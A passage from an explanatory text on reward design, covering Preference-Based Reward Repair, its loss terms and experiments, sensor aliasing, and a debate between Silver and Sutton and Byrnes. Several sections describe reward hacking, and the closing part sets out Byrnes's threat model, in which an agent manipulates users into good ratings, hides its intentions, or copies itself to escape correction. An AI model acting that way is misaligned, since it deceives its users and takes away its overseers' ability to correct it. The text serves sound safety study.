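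They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds, using one of the three ways of choosing settings at a time. The researchers compared the 36 resulting designs by counting how often a car using each one broke any of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the program's choices led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also watched the car in each proposed setting and rated its behaviour, which was worse in the program's choices than on the crowded roads. The sample was small, and all the experts came from the researchers' own institution.

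The car broke none of the seven rules in several of the settings the experts rated as the clearest failures. In some of these, it narrowly missed another car. A program that searched for rule violations would not have found these cases.

Sometimes a feature is missing, so no weights produce good behaviour in a new setting. The designer can then add the feature, such as "broken" for the boxes, and the program recalculates its belief from all the earlier rewards with the new feature included. This requires the new feature's value in the earlier settings, which a simulator can supply but a recording from a weight pad cannot.

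### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Both methods assume that the written reward works somewhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from rewards that lead to bad behaviour in the training environment itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a correction g to the written reward r̂:

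r(s, a, s') = r̂(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s').

Some g always makes this equation true, because g is the difference between the two rewards. If the written reward is wrong on only a few transitions, g should be easier to learn than r.

PBRR also needs a reference policy, which can be a rough one that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record some trajectories from it and the same number from the reference policy.
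3. Have a person compare every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other.
4. Train a neural network for g on all the comparisons so far, and add it to the original reward.

The reference policy provides trajectories to contrast with those of a robot that always presses on the pad. If a person compared only the pressing trajectories, their choices would show which presses look better, but not that the robot should deliver the box.

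#### The loss function

Let g(τ) be the discounted sum of the corrections along a trajectory τ. The program separates the comparisons that the original reward ranks correctly from those it gets wrong, and then looks for the g that minimises

preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred τ)² over wrongly ranked pairs.

- The preference loss makes the corrected reward agree with the person. If the preferred trajectory has a return d higher than the other one, the loss for that pair is log(1 + e^−d).
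- The λ₁ term keeps the correction near 0 where the written reward was already right about the order.
- The λ₂ term discourages changes to the trajectory that the person preferred. To fix a wrong order, the program therefore has to lower the return of the other one.

Suppose that the robot presses on the pad and the reference policy delivers the box slowly. The person prefers the delivery, but the written reward gives the press a higher return. The program could lower one or raise the other:

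| Attempt | Written return | Press lowered by 1 | Slow delivery raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on the pad | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fast delivery (not tried yet) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slow delivery (reference policy) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Either change puts the slow delivery 0.6 ahead of the press and reduces the preference loss for this pair from 0.91 to 0.44. But if the program lowers the reward for the press, the best remaining option is the fast delivery, which the robot will discover. If the program raises the reward for the slow delivery instead, the robot will copy the reference policy. The λ₂ term determines which change is chosen, since its average for this pair is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

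The researchers saw this difference in a small garden where a robot had to water tomatoes. The reference policy visited only three of the tomato cells. Without the λ₁ and λ₂ terms, the program overvalued that policy's route, and the robot did not explore the rest of the garden.

#### When the written reward is not too generous

Lowering returns is the right kind of fix if the written reward r̂ is too generous, meaning that it is at least as high as the true reward r on every transition. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking in a similar way, requiring the written reward to be far above the true one for some state and action. Errors that make the written reward too high matter most in practice because training leads the agent to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that such errors account for most cases in a well-known list of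 reward hacking examples.

The assumption can still be false. Say the pad misses every box that leans against the wall, so the written reward for such a delivery is 0, the same as for doing nothing. The right correction would raise the reward for the leaning box, but the λ₂ term penalizes that change, so the program may instead lower the reward for doing nothing.

PBRR therefore weakens both extra terms as evidence accumulates, by setting their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs. Each weight is 1 with 10 such pairs and 0.01 with 1,000, so the preference loss eventually dominates and can raise rewards that are too low.

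This worked in tests. When the written reward penalised three of the nine tomatoes that the robot should have watered, PBRR still reached nearly the best performance, but it needed more comparisons. In a traffic task, where the written reward left out the term for speed, one round was enough. A third test, which reduced the penalty for critical cases in a pandemic to a twentieth of its original value, is weaker evidence for this assumption than the paper suggests, because a smaller penalty makes a reward more generous.

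#### Results on four tasks

The main experiments used the tomato garden and the three simulators in which EARS, the method that asks about imagined trajectories, was later tested. In each case, training on the written reward led to a known failure:

| Task | Result of training on the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | The robot stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
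| Traffic | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast | 361 |
| Insulin | Treatment is cheap but the patient's health suffers | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Strict rules stay in force when infections are low | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR did much better than the other methods on every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Two rounds took 722 comparisons for the tomato task, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. The final policy was better than the reference policy on all four tasks. The researchers later increased the number of runs to nine each for PBRR and four other methods. On every task but traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each of the others in at least one round, and none was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun.

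Learning a reward from scratch could go wrong even with plenty of data. After 1,800 comparisons in the garden, one such method had learned that entering a tomato cell is good, because people should prefer trajectories that visit more tomato cells. The resulting policy stayed on a single tomato. The written reward already contained the information this method failed to learn.

A program made the choices in place of people, using the true reward with some random errors. At the pace of OpenAI's backflip experiment, people would need up to 14 hours for the two pandemic rounds, and whole trajectories are harder to judge than short clips. In the garden, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise. At that level, a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

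PBRR did about equally well with a reference policy that had random weights, so the reference policy does not have to be competent. The written reward does need to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the garden.

#### What the repair guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes perfect judgements about every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce.

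The guarantee does not extend to the best policy. Once the robot does better than the reference policy, the person's choices agree with the reward, so the program makes no further corrections. For example, if the robot scratches the boxes it delivers and the reference policy drops half of them, every comparison favours the robot, and none shows that it could avoid the scratches.

A variant of PBRR can compare other pairs of policies when these would be more informative. Its total regret over T rounds has been proven to grow at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that returns are weighted sums of known features. The four main experiments did not use this variant.

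A repaired reward can also fail when a policy is trained on it for longer than the policies used in the repair. New policies trained on the repaired insulin reward did well at first, but their performance fell when training continued for much longer. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as long as those used in the repair.

Comparisons can also come from ordinary use. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) extracts them from moments when a person takes over from a robot. The person presumably prefers the corrected movement to the one it replaced, and the timing of the intervention provides further comparisons between the robot's earlier movements. *IR$^3$* (2026) looks for errors in the trained model instead. It compares a language model's answers before and after training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change, using the same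 reweighting formula that predicts which failures training makes more common. Several rewards can explain the same change, so the reconstruction may not match the reward the designer used.

### Errors that no correction can reach

PBRR could repair the tomato reward because its correction had access to the robot's visits to the sprinkler. The weight pad is a harder case. If the correction depends only on the pad's reading, the corrected payment is

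pay(401) + g(401)

for the box and for the pressing arm alike. The person prefers the delivery every time, but changing g(401) moves both returns by the same amount. If the two attempts take equally long, the difference d stays at 0 and the preference loss for the pair stays at log 2, or 0.69, however many comparisons the person makes. A designer who finds pairs like this should look at the sensors, not collect more preferences.

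Inverse reward design has the same limitation. Its candidate rewards all depend on the same features, so each one gives the press and the delivery the same return, and planning for the worst case does not distinguish the two. Assisted reward design can at least show the designer a setting in which the robot presses on the pad. The designer will then find that no choice of weights helps.

Before buying a sensor, the designer can base the correction on more of the information the program already has. The formula for g includes the action, so g can differ between pressing down and opening the gripper. The camera or earlier readings may also show what happened. The *CriticHack* repair, which scores re-rendered images, similarly uses object positions that the original reward model did not receive.

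These options fail when two histories contain the same readings and actions but should receive different rewards, as when a closed box breaks silently. A person who opens the boxes after each attempt can see which ones broke, but the correction still has to assign the same reward to broken and intact boxes. At best it can learn an average, which becomes wrong when the policy changes, as in the earlier example.

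The designer then has to make the two states produce different readings. Sometimes the robot can do this itself, for example by shaking the box and listening. Sometimes changing the scene is enough, as with the white lines that helped people judge depth in the video of the robot hand. If neither works, the program can reward the states differently only with a new or better-placed sensor. If that isn't possible, the designer can only try to prevent one of the states, for instance by putting a guard around the pad so that the arm cannot reach it.

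### Building rewards from measured signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose making correction a permanent part of the reward. They expect future agents to learn from their own experience over months or years, and think human judgement is a poor source of reward for such agents. Experts who rate plans before anyone has tried them will reject good ideas they don't understand.

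They would rather use signals that measure a plan's effects, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's report that a cake tasted good. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward. The user also gives feedback, and the program adjusts the network to increase the user's satisfaction. In a simple version, the reward is

w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate.

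The agent maximises this sum, while the user's feedback changes the weights. If the agent keeps suggesting walks at midnight and the user complains, the program can raise w₂. In this way, a little feedback could guide a lot of learning.

Silver and Sutton argue that designers can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent that makes too many paperclips would cause concern, and the program would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people change the goals they set for each other when someone games the system, and acknowledge that this method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

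#### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent can raise any measured signal in ways that the user does not want. It can attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to exercise.
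2. Feedback only selects a combination of signals. If every combination rewards some dangerous behaviour, a better way of selecting does not help. Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit".
3. The feedback is itself a measured signal, so the agent can force or manipulate the user into giving a good rating.
4. Correction requires that people can still switch off the agent or change its reward. An agent that plans well will foresee this and may hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

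If the program sees only the step count, the tracker on the paint shaker is a case of aliasing. Forcing a good rating is close to tampering. The second step resembles Turner's argument about weighted sums of a camera's colour values.

Byrnes accepts that training an agent, watching it and fixing the reward works today and will keep working for a while. But that would not show that the method will work later, because an agent that learns to plan around a closed cafeteria could also learn to plan around its programmers.

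#### Possible replies

Byrnes's second step is open to question. The figure of 100 weights is Byrnes's own interpretation of a brief proposal. Silver and Sutton describe a network that receives all of the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, so it could also learn to detect whether the user is wearing the tracker. That would make cheating harder, though the agent may still find something that the network misclassifies.

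Whether every combination is dangerous also depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only send messages cannot attach anything to a paint shaker, and the robot without paint could do no better than gather the blue blocks. A designer could use such rewards for agents with few abilities and watch for problems before giving them more. But the proposal is meant for agents that act on their own in the real world for years.

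Another reply is that the reward does not stay fixed long enough for the agent to exploit it. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as its paperclip-making began to upset them, though he added that this still needs an enormous amount of research. The reply is convincing for harm that users notice early and can still undo. It is weaker if the agent foresees complaints and prevents them, or if users see only what the agent shows them, since feedback from misled evaluators can reward the deception.

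Designers could also limit how far ahead the agent plans, as MONA does. Byrnes agrees that this might reduce the danger, but points out that it gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Another hope is that the trained agent will not pursue its reward so single-mindedly. Byrnes thinks errors in what the agent learns could cancel out errors in the reward, but sees no reason to expect it.

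The PBRR experiments give Silver and Sutton limited support by showing that feedback can repair rewards that led to serious failures, including one in which a sprinkler made dry tomatoes look watered. But the simulated person in those experiments always judged by the true reward, and the agents could not influence that person's choices or stop the repair. Byrnes's objection depends on agents having those abilities. He thinks a reward function that would make a highly capable agent safe probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.
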